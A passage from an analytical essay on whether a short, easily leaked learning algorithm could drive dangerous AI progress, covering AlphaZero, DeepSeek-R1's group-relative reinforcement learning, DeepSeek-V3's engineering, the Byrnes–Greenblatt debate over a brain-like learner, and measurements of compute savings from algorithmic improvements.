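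Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed still more. Their program, AlphaZero, has one network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and an expected result, v. The search uses both and returns better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training reduces this error:

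l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖w‖²

The first term compares the expected result with the real one. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those that the search found, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better move probabilities to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero exploited the symmetry of the Go board by rotating and reflecting positions. It also replaced its best version only when a new one won 55 percent of their games, and it tuned its search settings automatically. AlphaZero did none of this and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. With nearly the same settings, it beat the leading shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70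 million.

This is the best example in the record of a system getting stronger as its builders removed parts. However, DeepMind had trained its strongest version of AlphaGo Zero for 100 times as long, and Silver and colleagues did not repeat that effort, so the 60–40 win was not over the best complicated system. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 specialized chips were generating its practice games. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of each game, so it could simulate any future perfectly and always find out who had won, which is possible for few problems outside games.

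### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. Its simplest form for neural networks is the policy gradient, which Williams published in 1992:

w ← w + η × A × ∇log P(answer)

P(answer) is the probability that the model gives the answer it just gave. The advantage, A, measures how much better that answer did than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

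The hard part is working out what to expect. The usual method for language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network for this, often about as large as the first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a cheaper rule that their company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had introduced a year earlier. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage depends only on the group's rewards r:

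Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

For example, suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The full rule also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.

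Guo and colleagues applied this to a model trained only to predict text. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple output format, and gave it no examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on a hard American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its work.

The group-relative rule can't teach a model that never succeeds. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are all zero. If the model had a 15.6 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its average at the start of training, about 93 percent of groups (1 − 0.844¹⁶) would include at least one right answer. If the chance were one in a thousand, fewer than 2 percent would. Policy gradients needed a model that was already fairly good, which largely explains why they took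 more than 30 years to have this effect.

The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues note that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so part of the model's initial skill may have come indirectly from a competitor. They also needed tens of thousands of questions with answers that a program could check.

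In a comparison on mathematics problems using a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than the newer rule at a common default setting, but nearly caught up when one number was changed from 0.95 to 1.0. Anyone who had tested PPO only at the default would have underestimated it. The newer rule's main benefit was therefore saving memory and tuning effort.

The first trained model, R1-Zero, produced text that mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The released model, R1, went through a much longer process, with several rounds of training, about 800,000 curated examples, and separate models to score helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, argues that the order of the rounds matters because scoring by a neural network works only after the earlier rounds have made the model's reasoning solid.

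The extra work raised the mathematics score only from 77.9 to 79.8 percent, but it raised R1's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 24.7 to 87.6 percent and its score on one test of code editing from 12.2 to 53.3 percent. The short rule produced nearly all of the model's skill at contest mathematics, while the long process made it useful to ordinary people. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities should probably care more about the skill at mathematics than the general helpfulness, though skill at code editing is also worrying.

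### How small the programs get

Karpathy's *microgpt*, one of the shortest complete versions of a modern language model, is a single file of 200 lines that trains a small transformer and then generates text with it. Julio points out in *Demystifying AI* that the file imports only three small modules that come with Python, so it doesn't rely on a large software library. Backpropagation takes 38 of the lines, not counting blank ones. At 50 lines to a page, the whole program fills four pages, which confirms premise 1 almost literally.

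The program has 4,192 weights and trains on 32,000 first names. At the start, its predictions are no better than picking at random from 27 symbols. After 1,000 training steps, they are about as good as picking at random from 11, and the program produces plausible names such as "kamon" and "karai". Karpathy says of the algorithm in the file that "everything else is just efficiency".

A larger project by the same author, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), covers every stage from raw text to a chatbot. Its first release had around 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025) and could, for about $100, train a model that more or less held a conversation. By early 2026, the project could train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019, in about two hours on eight rented GPUs, for $48. Training the original had cost about $43,000. A post from the project, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*,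 puts the code needed to beat GPT-2 at only about 1,000 lines. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the project's notes liken talking to the resulting model to talking to a kindergartener.

Code that only runs a trained model can be even shorter. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, including 600 bytes for the transformer itself. The program has to load the weights from a separate file.

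### What a frontier developer adds

The *nanochat* model takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 has the same basic design but took roughly 80,000 times as much, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the standard rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). A laptop running *microgpt* at ten million operations a second, which is generous for plain Python, would need about ten billion years to do as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3's training. The phrase "just efficiency" therefore covers the whole difference between *microgpt*, which invents first names, and a useful assistant.

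*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek closed that gap. The model has 671 billion weights, but each token uses only 37 billion, because it passes through only a few of the specialized subnetworks in a layer. Those subnetworks are on different machines, so in a simple setup the 2,048 GPUs would spend about as much time sending data to each other as calculating. The engineers designed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the GPUs do both at once. They also wrote their own code for moving data between machines, partly in the chip's low-level instructions.

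Another saving came from storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which can double the speed of the main calculations. The engineers noticed that their GPUs kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long lists of such numbers. In a test with lists of 4,096 numbers, the error reached nearly 2 percent. They fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 numbers. Nobody would guess this problem from the equations of a transformer, and a team that didn't notice it might conclude that 8-bit training doesn't work.

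Many of the individual tricks are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. One keeps the subnetworks equally busy by slightly lowering the priority of every overloaded subnetwork after each training step and slightly raising that of every idle one. The report contains dozens of these tricks, and they have to work together.

A rival who knew the core method but none of these engineering tricks might take four times as long to train the model. Fully overlapping calculation and communication saves at most about half the time, and using 8-bit numbers saves at most about half of what remains. DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, so the rival would pay perhaps $22 million. That would be a real handicap, but it would not stop a large company or a government. The $5.6 million excludes the earlier research and test runs, where a team learns which tricks work and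 which ruin a training run. A rival without that experience might first pay for several failures.

A method can be long and still be public. DeepSeek published all of this, and in early 2025 it released the code for DualPipe and several other components, so other companies could download engineering that DeepSeek had spent a year on.

### The wait between a rule and its use

| Advance | Small working program | First stated | Decisive use | What the rule was waiting for |
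|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 38 lines | 1970, in general form | 2012, image recognition | GPUs, labeled photographs |
| Attention | 200 lines, including backpropagation | 2014 | 2020, GPT-3 | a design without the running summary, far more text and compute |
| Tree search | about 100 lines for a simple game | 2006 | 2016, AlphaGo | neural networks that can judge a position |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | a few lines on top of an existing model | 1992 (group-relative rule: 2024) | 2024–2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | good language models, questions that a program can check |

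The dates of decisive use are debatable, but other reasonable dates would show the same pattern. For three of the four advances, the delay was a decade or more and was unrelated to the length of the rule. This might seem reassuring, because if the next core learner also needs 20 years of supporting work, everyone will have time to prepare.

The last row suggests otherwise. Policy gradients took three decades to lead to a famous result, but the group-relative rule led to a famous model within about a year, because the language models, GPUs and test questions were already there. Today there are also enormous data centers, trillions of words of collected text, and AI systems that write most of the code at leading companies. A new core learner that could use these might spread without any delay. If it needed something quite different, such as a rich simulated world or a new kind of chip, the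 old delays would be a better guide to how long it would take.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known summary of this history is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that use more computation eventually do better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and he wanted researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries, rather than what they had already discovered themselves.

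AlphaZero fits this pattern very well. Chess programmers had spent decades refining successful handcrafted methods, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. R1-Zero fits too. Guo and colleagues left out human examples of reasoning because they suspected these would hold the model back, and the model did well without them.

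The later history of chess fits less well. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to replace human knowledge about how to judge positions, but they kept the handcrafted search with its long list of special tricks. Stockfish went back to the top of the computer rankings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection in a reply to Sutton, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks and the data.

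Even if Sutton is entirely right about general methods, a general method doesn't have to be short. DeepSeek-V3 contains almost no handwritten knowledge of grammar or algebra, but its training system is long and intricate. Sutton's claim is also about which methods work best as computation gets cheaper, so it gives much more support to a short algorithm that needs a lot of computation than to one that would run on a few chips.

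### The advances people forget

These four advances are famous partly because each has a formula that fits on one line. A formula is easier to present in a lecture than three years of cleaning up training data, so short ideas may be overrepresented among the advances people remember. Suppose half of all important advances are short ideas and half are diffuse improvements, and that people later remember 90% of the short ideas but only 30% of the diffuse improvements. Short ideas would then make up three quarters of the advances they remember.

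The *nanochat* project, which keeps a public table of the training time needed to match GPT-2, shows some sign of this. Its biggest improvement in early 2026 cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a different collection of training text. Probably nobody will teach that change in a course. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes algorithmic insights as "often conceptually compact", and "often" seems about right. The report also counts design know-how as an insight, and says that insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

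The short versions that people know also came later than the discoveries. Karpathy's 200 lines came out almost nine years after the transformer, at the end of what he calls a decade-long obsession with simplifying language models. His program has no second stack of layers and no sine waves, and it uses simpler normalization than the models it imitates. In 2017 nobody knew which parts of the transformer were essential. Likewise, AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, came before AlphaZero and was more complicated. If a dangerous learner follows the same pattern, its first version will be messier than the one that ends up in textbooks. A messy version is harder to explain in one conversation but no harder to copy onto a memory stick, and someone could steal it without understanding which parts matter.

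Other simple ideas failed or had limited success. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron had an even simpler learning rule than backpropagation, but a single layer can't learn something as basic as "one or the other but not both". Boltzmann machines, from the 1980s, had an elegant learning rule but were too slow for most purposes. In 2017, the year of the transformer, Hinton and two colleagues published an appealing design called capsule networks, which few people use today. Researchers publish thousands of compact ideas every year, and nearly all of them have little effect on the field.

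These failures suggest that outsiders could not easily find the working idea for themselves, but they are consistent with premise 1, which says only that the idea will be short. There are a huge number of short ideas, and somebody has to pay for the experiments that pick out the one that works. In 2016, attention, shortcuts between layers and normalization were all public, and any of a hundred groups could have combined them. Once the first group had done so and reported that it worked, the others no longer had to search.

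## The human brain as evidence for a simple undiscovered learner

The history of AI shows that short ideas can matter a great deal, but it can't show that a much better core learner remains undiscovered. The human brain might show this. By age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because the child also learns by seeing, touching and moving, but the gap is still very large.

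### Byrnes's case

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He claims that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering labor. As an example of the missing ability, he describes an AI that founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people do this without a smarter being assigning them tasks, so he argues that some algorithm must be able to do it too.

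He makes four observations about the brain. The cortex, its folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. And with this same design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

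In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes relied most on the last point and on the uniformity of the cortex. He argued that nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled rocket engineering, except in very broad regularities, such as patterns recurring and things being made of other things. He doesn't see how a learner that assumes only such regularities could be impossibly complicated. He is in effect betting that a learner needs no more than a page of assumptions about the world.

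The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978, long before the essay, that the cortex runs one algorithm everywhere, because the regions that handle sight, hearing and touch look so alike under a microscope. Mriganka Sur and colleagues later redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally receives sound. Cells in the hearing region came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. But the regions do differ. In primates, the main visual area has about twice as many cells under each patch of surface as other areas do, and the main motor area almost lacks one of the cortex's six layers.

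Uniformity is also weak evidence about how long a description of the algorithm would be. If 100 million units share a design, a description has to cover only one of them, but that might take a page or a thousand pages. Byrnes himself stresses that nobody knows how the unit works. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and the simulations built on them are toy models.

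### His estimates

Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects the step from the first impressive result to superintelligence (a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Once the method is public and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world could probably train a superintelligence, so he thinks watching the giant data centers would help only marginally. He thinks the new learner is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

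His other remarks allow a rough check of the compute figure. He says the new learner would need a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's language models. He uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the learner would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. He also expects researchers would in practice use something like ten H100s, a common data-center GPU, for a couple of weeks. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, ten H100s do about 1.2 × 10²² operations in two weeks, so the two figures roughly agree. At the $3 per GPU-hour that *nanochat* users pay, the run would cost about $10,000. A single gaming GPU, perhaps a fifth as fast as an H100, would need almost two years rather than the many months Byrnes mentions, but the difference hardly affects who could afford the run.

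Byrnes bases the estimate on his opinions about what exactly the brain computes. The essay doesn't defend the estimate, though he points readers to an earlier post for some of his reasoning. Someone who accepts all four observations about the brain could still think the learner needs a thousand times more compute than Byrnes estimates.

### What fits in a genome

The genome step is easier to test. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion bases, and each is one of four chemical letters, so each takes 2 bits:

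3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

A brain has around 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. So the genome can't specify people's skills connection by connection. It must contain rules for growing and adjusting connections, and most of the detail must come from running those rules and from experience. Byrnes therefore has good reason to treat the brain as mostly a learner.

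However, the 775-megabyte figure provides almost no evidence that the learner would fit on a few pages. At 2,000 characters a page, 775 megabytes would fill 387,500 pages.

Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves about a tenth of human DNA, or 78 megabytes, and that most of the rest can mutate without harm. Protein-coding DNA makes up only about 1.5 percent of the genome, or 12 megabytes, but it leaves out the instructions for when and where to make each protein. Most genes are active in the brain, but many of them do routine jobs in every other organ too, and nobody has a good way to separate the instructions for learning from those for keeping a cell alive. If the core learner took up a hundredth of the 78 megabytes, it would still fill 390 pages. To fit on five pages, it could take up only about one part in 8,000.

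Byrnes's argument doesn't require developers to reproduce the whole brain, and he doesn't expect anyone to understand all of it before superintelligence arrives. For example, the genome determines which muscles contract when a person vomits, and an AI developer can skip that. But the genome's size doesn't show how much a developer can skip, so it gives only an upper limit on the length of the learning algorithm, and that limit is far above a few pages.

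The programmer John Carmack, who helped create Doom and Quake and now works on AGI, made a similar prediction in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. In a 2023 interview with the news site Dallas Innovates, he also appealed to the genome, putting the brain's share of it at about 40 megabytes. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope.

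At thirty thousand lines, Carmack's program would fill 600 pages rather than a few. That is nearly four times the length of the first release of *nanochat*, though it would still fit easily on a memory stick. The ideas on his envelopes are closer to premise 1. If good programmers already know how to write most of the 600 pages, a leaker has to pass on only those ideas.

### What the genome leaves out

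One reader objected that the size of the genome understates the algorithm's complexity. A fertilized egg contains working machinery as well as DNA, and the womb does part of the construction, so pieces of the algorithm might come from outside the genes. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too. This seems mostly right, but it leaves out the role of physics. A gene specifies the order of a protein's amino acids, and the protein then folds and binds to other molecules according to physical laws that aren't encoded in the genome. Someone simulating a brain molecule by molecule would have to write those laws into the program, though this probably wouldn't be necessary for someone who had worked out what the brain computes.

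The same reader suspected that DNA is so compressed that a megabyte of it contains more separate ideas than a megabyte of ordinary code. Carmack, by contrast, thinks the brain's share of the DNA is loosely coded. The 78-megabyte figure can't resolve the disagreement because it is a count of letters, not ideas.

Experience adds far more information than the egg or the womb does, but it counts as data, not as part of the learner. Byrnes points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one. Deaf children in Nicaragua created Nicaraguan Sign Language when schools first brought them together around 1980. Byrnes says a language model trained from scratch on text without grammar would not start producing grammar.

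This example may help Byrnes less than he thinks. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky cite the same children as evidence that people are born with much specific knowledge of grammar. If they are right, part of the brain's success with language comes from built-in content, and a learner that matched it would need a longer description. Byrnes would presumably say that the children needed only a general habit of finding and making patterns, which also fits the facts about Nicaragua.

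### The step from chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago. Their genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Listing which letters changed and what each became takes about 10.5 bits per change, or 23 megabytes in all (ignoring longer stretches that one line gained or lost). If a tenth of the changes fall in DNA that matters, about 2 megabytes remain. That is still more than 1,000 pages of text, and it covers digestion, skin and immunity as well as the brain.

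The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the last step, from an animal that fishes for termites with a stick to one that builds rockets, needed few changes once the rest of the learner was in place. It gives no information about how long a description of a chimpanzee's brain would be, so it supports Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years better than it supports premise 1.

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees in much the same way in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Hanson thought that the human advantage came largely from culture. Once people could pass on what they had learned, discoveries accumulated over generations without requiring any great improvement in the individual brain. This fits the dates fairly well, since our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for only the last 12,000. Something like 100 billion people have shared the "one design" behind the invention of physics,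 and nearly all of them had no part in inventing it.

So Byrnes's gaming GPU might be enough for a system that learns existing physics from books, as a student does, but rediscovering physics without the books could take the equivalent of a great many lifetimes. The objection still offers little protection, because the new learner would have the books. Byrnes adds that AI copies could run faster than people, use more artificial neurons, and merge what each had learned, so their culture might accumulate much faster than ours.

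### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that if a far better learner existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be fairly smooth. Byrnes concedes that when a technology could be extremely profitable, it rarely sees a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. The exceptions he lists are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a baseball bat shape that players adopted in 2025, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the study of cause and effect in statistics, where he thinks confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

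The suitcase is a weak precedent because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for a better one. The 3-SAT algorithm is a closer precedent, since specialists had strong reasons to look for it and still missed it.

Byrnes's main answer is the cortex, a learning algorithm that plainly works but that nobody understands. At least one important idea about learning therefore remains undiscovered. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the field has already found everything worth finding, but it doesn't show that the missing idea is simple. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without figuring it out, which is some evidence that the idea is complicated.

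### A thirty-page guide

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in a comment on the essay. He doesn't dispute that intelligence might have a simple core. But he argues that much of what makes modern language models work also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and that getting from that core to current systems still took many years of research. He also thinks the brain looks much more complex than a language model.

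Greenblatt expects weaker versions of a new learner to come first. An early version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses to reach the level of a top expert, and developers would run it on a huge cluster, possibly combined with a language model. Such a system would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. By Byrnes's figures, a learner a thousand times less efficient than the one he describes would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same as GPT-4. Large companies could afford that long before hobbyists could afford the efficient version.

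Another participant supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works in small steps, and each step has to be useful. If the brain's learner contains, say, 20 innovations, a system with 8 of them should already be useful, and each of the remaining 12 might be hard to find. Someone else answered that when engineers copy a finished machine, the intermediate steps don't have to be useful. A steam engine copied part by part may do nothing until they add the last part.

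Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly. But he thinks that by the time a new learner does something impressive, meaning something that language models can't do, it will be almost finished, because anything that would stop it from reaching superintelligence would also have stopped it from getting that far. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to pass the best players. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He also noted that computer programs in general took many years to get through the human range at chess and Go.

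They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers would train an early version to imitate human text, as they do with language models, and so get useful results sooner and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes thinks this would hold the learner back, because a person who reflexively repeated what she heard would learn less than one who noticed that she hadn't understood and said "huh?". Greenblatt replied that the brain's own algorithm may not benefit from imitation, but that developers could still find some way to use the data. Developers have usually managed to combine methods, which slightly favors Greenblatt, but they haven't tested this on a brain-like learner because none has been built.

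In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), partly a response to Greenblatt, Byrnes argues that improvements to the core learner after the transformer have cut the compute needed to train language models by perhaps ten times since 2018, less than many people assume. He attributes much of the other progress to better data and to fitting software to particular chips. He thinks a brain-like learner would mostly avoid the long period of refinement, because it wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities and would need so little compute that researchers could run far more experiments. He admits that he has never trained a language model, and he doesn't consider the analogy very strong evidence.

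If Greenblatt is right, premise 1 could be true while premise 3 stayed false for a year or more. That would give the few companies with large enough clusters some time to act, provided they realized what they had.

### One insight or many parts

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the pace of progress and, more fundamentally, about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, so one team with a few deep insights might leave everyone else behind. Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from its content, a vast stock of particular knowledge and methods. He praised Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. He thought no single discovery would matter very much. AI developers would buy, copy and trade pieces, as firms do in other industries, and none would get far ahead.

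Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their debate in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero appeared. Yudkowsky argued that the program had made centuries of accumulated knowledge about Go unnecessary. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task with simple rules, so success at it is little evidence about systems that must do thousands of different jobs.

Language models have since provided some support for each of them. Chatbots acquired their facts through a general learner trained on text, and hand-built projects like Cyc never came close to matching them. But the text is itself an enormous stock of content. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a 2026 essay by Byrnes, argues that these systems get most of their abilities from absorbing ideas that people painstakingly built up, and that reinforcement learning then makes a comparatively small adjustment. On this account, Hanson was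 largely right that ability comes from accumulated content, but wrong about how machines would acquire it.

The many parts Hanson describes can therefore be real without slowing the spread of a simple learner. A rival had to buy or rebuild the parts when they were handwritten rules, but it can download most of them when they are in books and on web pages. Hanson's view is a strong objection to premise 1 only if many of the parts belong to the learner itself, as they would if the brain's 78 megabytes held hundreds of separate learning tricks.

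### After the Riemann proof

In 2025 Byrnes answered the claim that somebody would already have found a better learner by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of eternal fame, so it was evidently hard. He doubted that spending billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof. He also denied that its difficulty meant the proof had to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

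On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

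The proof doesn't undermine Byrnes's main point. The hypothesis was provable throughout the 167 years in which people failed to prove it, and decades without a brain-like learner likewise don't show that there isn't one. His doubt about money now looks weaker, because the billions that companies spent on AI led indirectly to a proof.

The first known proof is also extremely inelegant. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). A shorter proof may turn up, as happened with 3-SAT, and Williams mentions a rival draft of about 900 pages, written without AI, that mathematicians are still checking. In any case, the length of a proof about prime numbers is very weak evidence about the length of a learning algorithm.

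Whether the proof counts against Byrnes's view of language models is harder to judge. In comments on his 2026 essay, he wrote that people can do a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't do, "not now and not ever". He admitted that this was tricky to turn into concrete predictions. He was confident that future language models could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy, and he leaned toward thinking that they could not wipe out humanity either. He said that experts could quickly understand the AI mathematics he had seen with concepts they already had. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which built up new knowledge on a massive scale in days.

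The essay came out months before the Riemann proof, which will be a harder test. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the proof's 17 million lines contain a new theory, Byrnes's claim that language models mostly rework human ideas will look much weaker, but the proof is so long and rough that nobody can tell yet. Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the result isn't AGI, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. Byrnes could make the same point, since he complains that language models need people to keep a long project on track.

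The proof is more directly relevant to who might find the new learner. Byrnes expected language models to be helpful research tools in that search, like software libraries and search engines. After November, this looks like an underestimate. Yudkowsky, whose reaction appears in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

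A new learner can be tested by training it and measuring what it can do. If Byrnes is right about compute, each test needs so little that a company with 100,000 GPUs could run 10,000 of his two-week trainings side by side. But if he is also right that the learner looks useless until it is nearly complete, most of those runs would score badly and give little indication of what to try next, whereas a proof checker confirms each correct step. Greenblatt's version, in which half-finished learners are somewhat useful, would be much easier for AI systems to find, though each test would need more compute.

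## How much compute a known algorithm still needs

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how much compute an unbuilt learner would need, so neither can point to a measurement. Some measurements exist for language models. The transformer has been public since 2017, and its record is the best available test of premise 3, that many of the people who know a dangerous method can afford to use it.

One team attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. Another team estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by as much as 60-fold a year. These results seem to conflict but could both be roughly right, because the first figure describes whoever reaches a capability first and the second describes the groups that follow.

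### What a better method saves

The usual measure of how much compute a new method saves is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method uses divided by the compute the new one needs to match its results. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measured it on small copies of GPT-2. They trained a plain version with about 50 million weights for 50,000 steps and recorded its final error. The same network with rotary embeddings, a newer way of marking the order of words, reached that error after about 26,700 steps. A step takes the same compute in both versions, so the gain is 50,000 / 26,700, or about 1.87.

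The gain from a new method can depend on the size of the training run, though most earlier work treated it as one fixed number for each method. It can be written as a function f, where the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C / f(C). If f is 2 everywhere, everyone who learns the method needs half as much compute for the same performance. A method with an f of 2 on a laptop and 1,000 in a large data center is a scale-dependent improvement, and people who already have the most compute gain the most from knowing it.

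*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only builders with enough compute to use them, so progress stalls for anyone whose compute stops growing. A leaked algorithm of that kind would do little for a small group.

### Looking for a factor of 22,000

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, from hundreds of published language models, that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by half about every eight months. If anyone could have achieved that full reduction by reading the papers, a run that needed 22,000 chips with 2012 methods would have needed only one of those chips with 2023 methods, and premise 3 would look very strong.

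Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those savings by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They used a method called ablation, replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network then needed. The components included the optimizer, the normalization, the method of marking word order and the step-size schedule. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

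The separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, multiply to a predicted total of 21.7×. But the team measured a gain of only 7.9× when it compared the complete modern network with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design with a running summary. Byrnes suggests that the modern components suit one another, so a single old part reduces performance disproportionately. Someone missing one of the tricks therefore loses more than that trick's share of the total, and someone with only one probably gains less than was measured for it separately.

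Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few subnetworks (2×); better data (3×); and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). Multiplied by the gains from their own tests, these come to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found most of the missing factor by varying the size of the networks. For each design they trained a range of models and fitted the curve

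L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the error in predicting text, C is the training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To cut the removable error from 3.4 to 2.5, the transformer therefore needs 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much compute, and the LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much. The transformer's advantage should grow by a factor of 3.6 between those two levels, which is close to the measured increase from 7.9× to 29×.

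The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 41 billion weights and 40 billion tokens under the old advice, and about 5 billion weights and 320 billion tokens under the new. The new split reaches the same error with 3.4 times less compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP the gain is only about 1.2×, so the idea of using a smaller model and more text, though very simple, saved little compute for anyone with a small budget.

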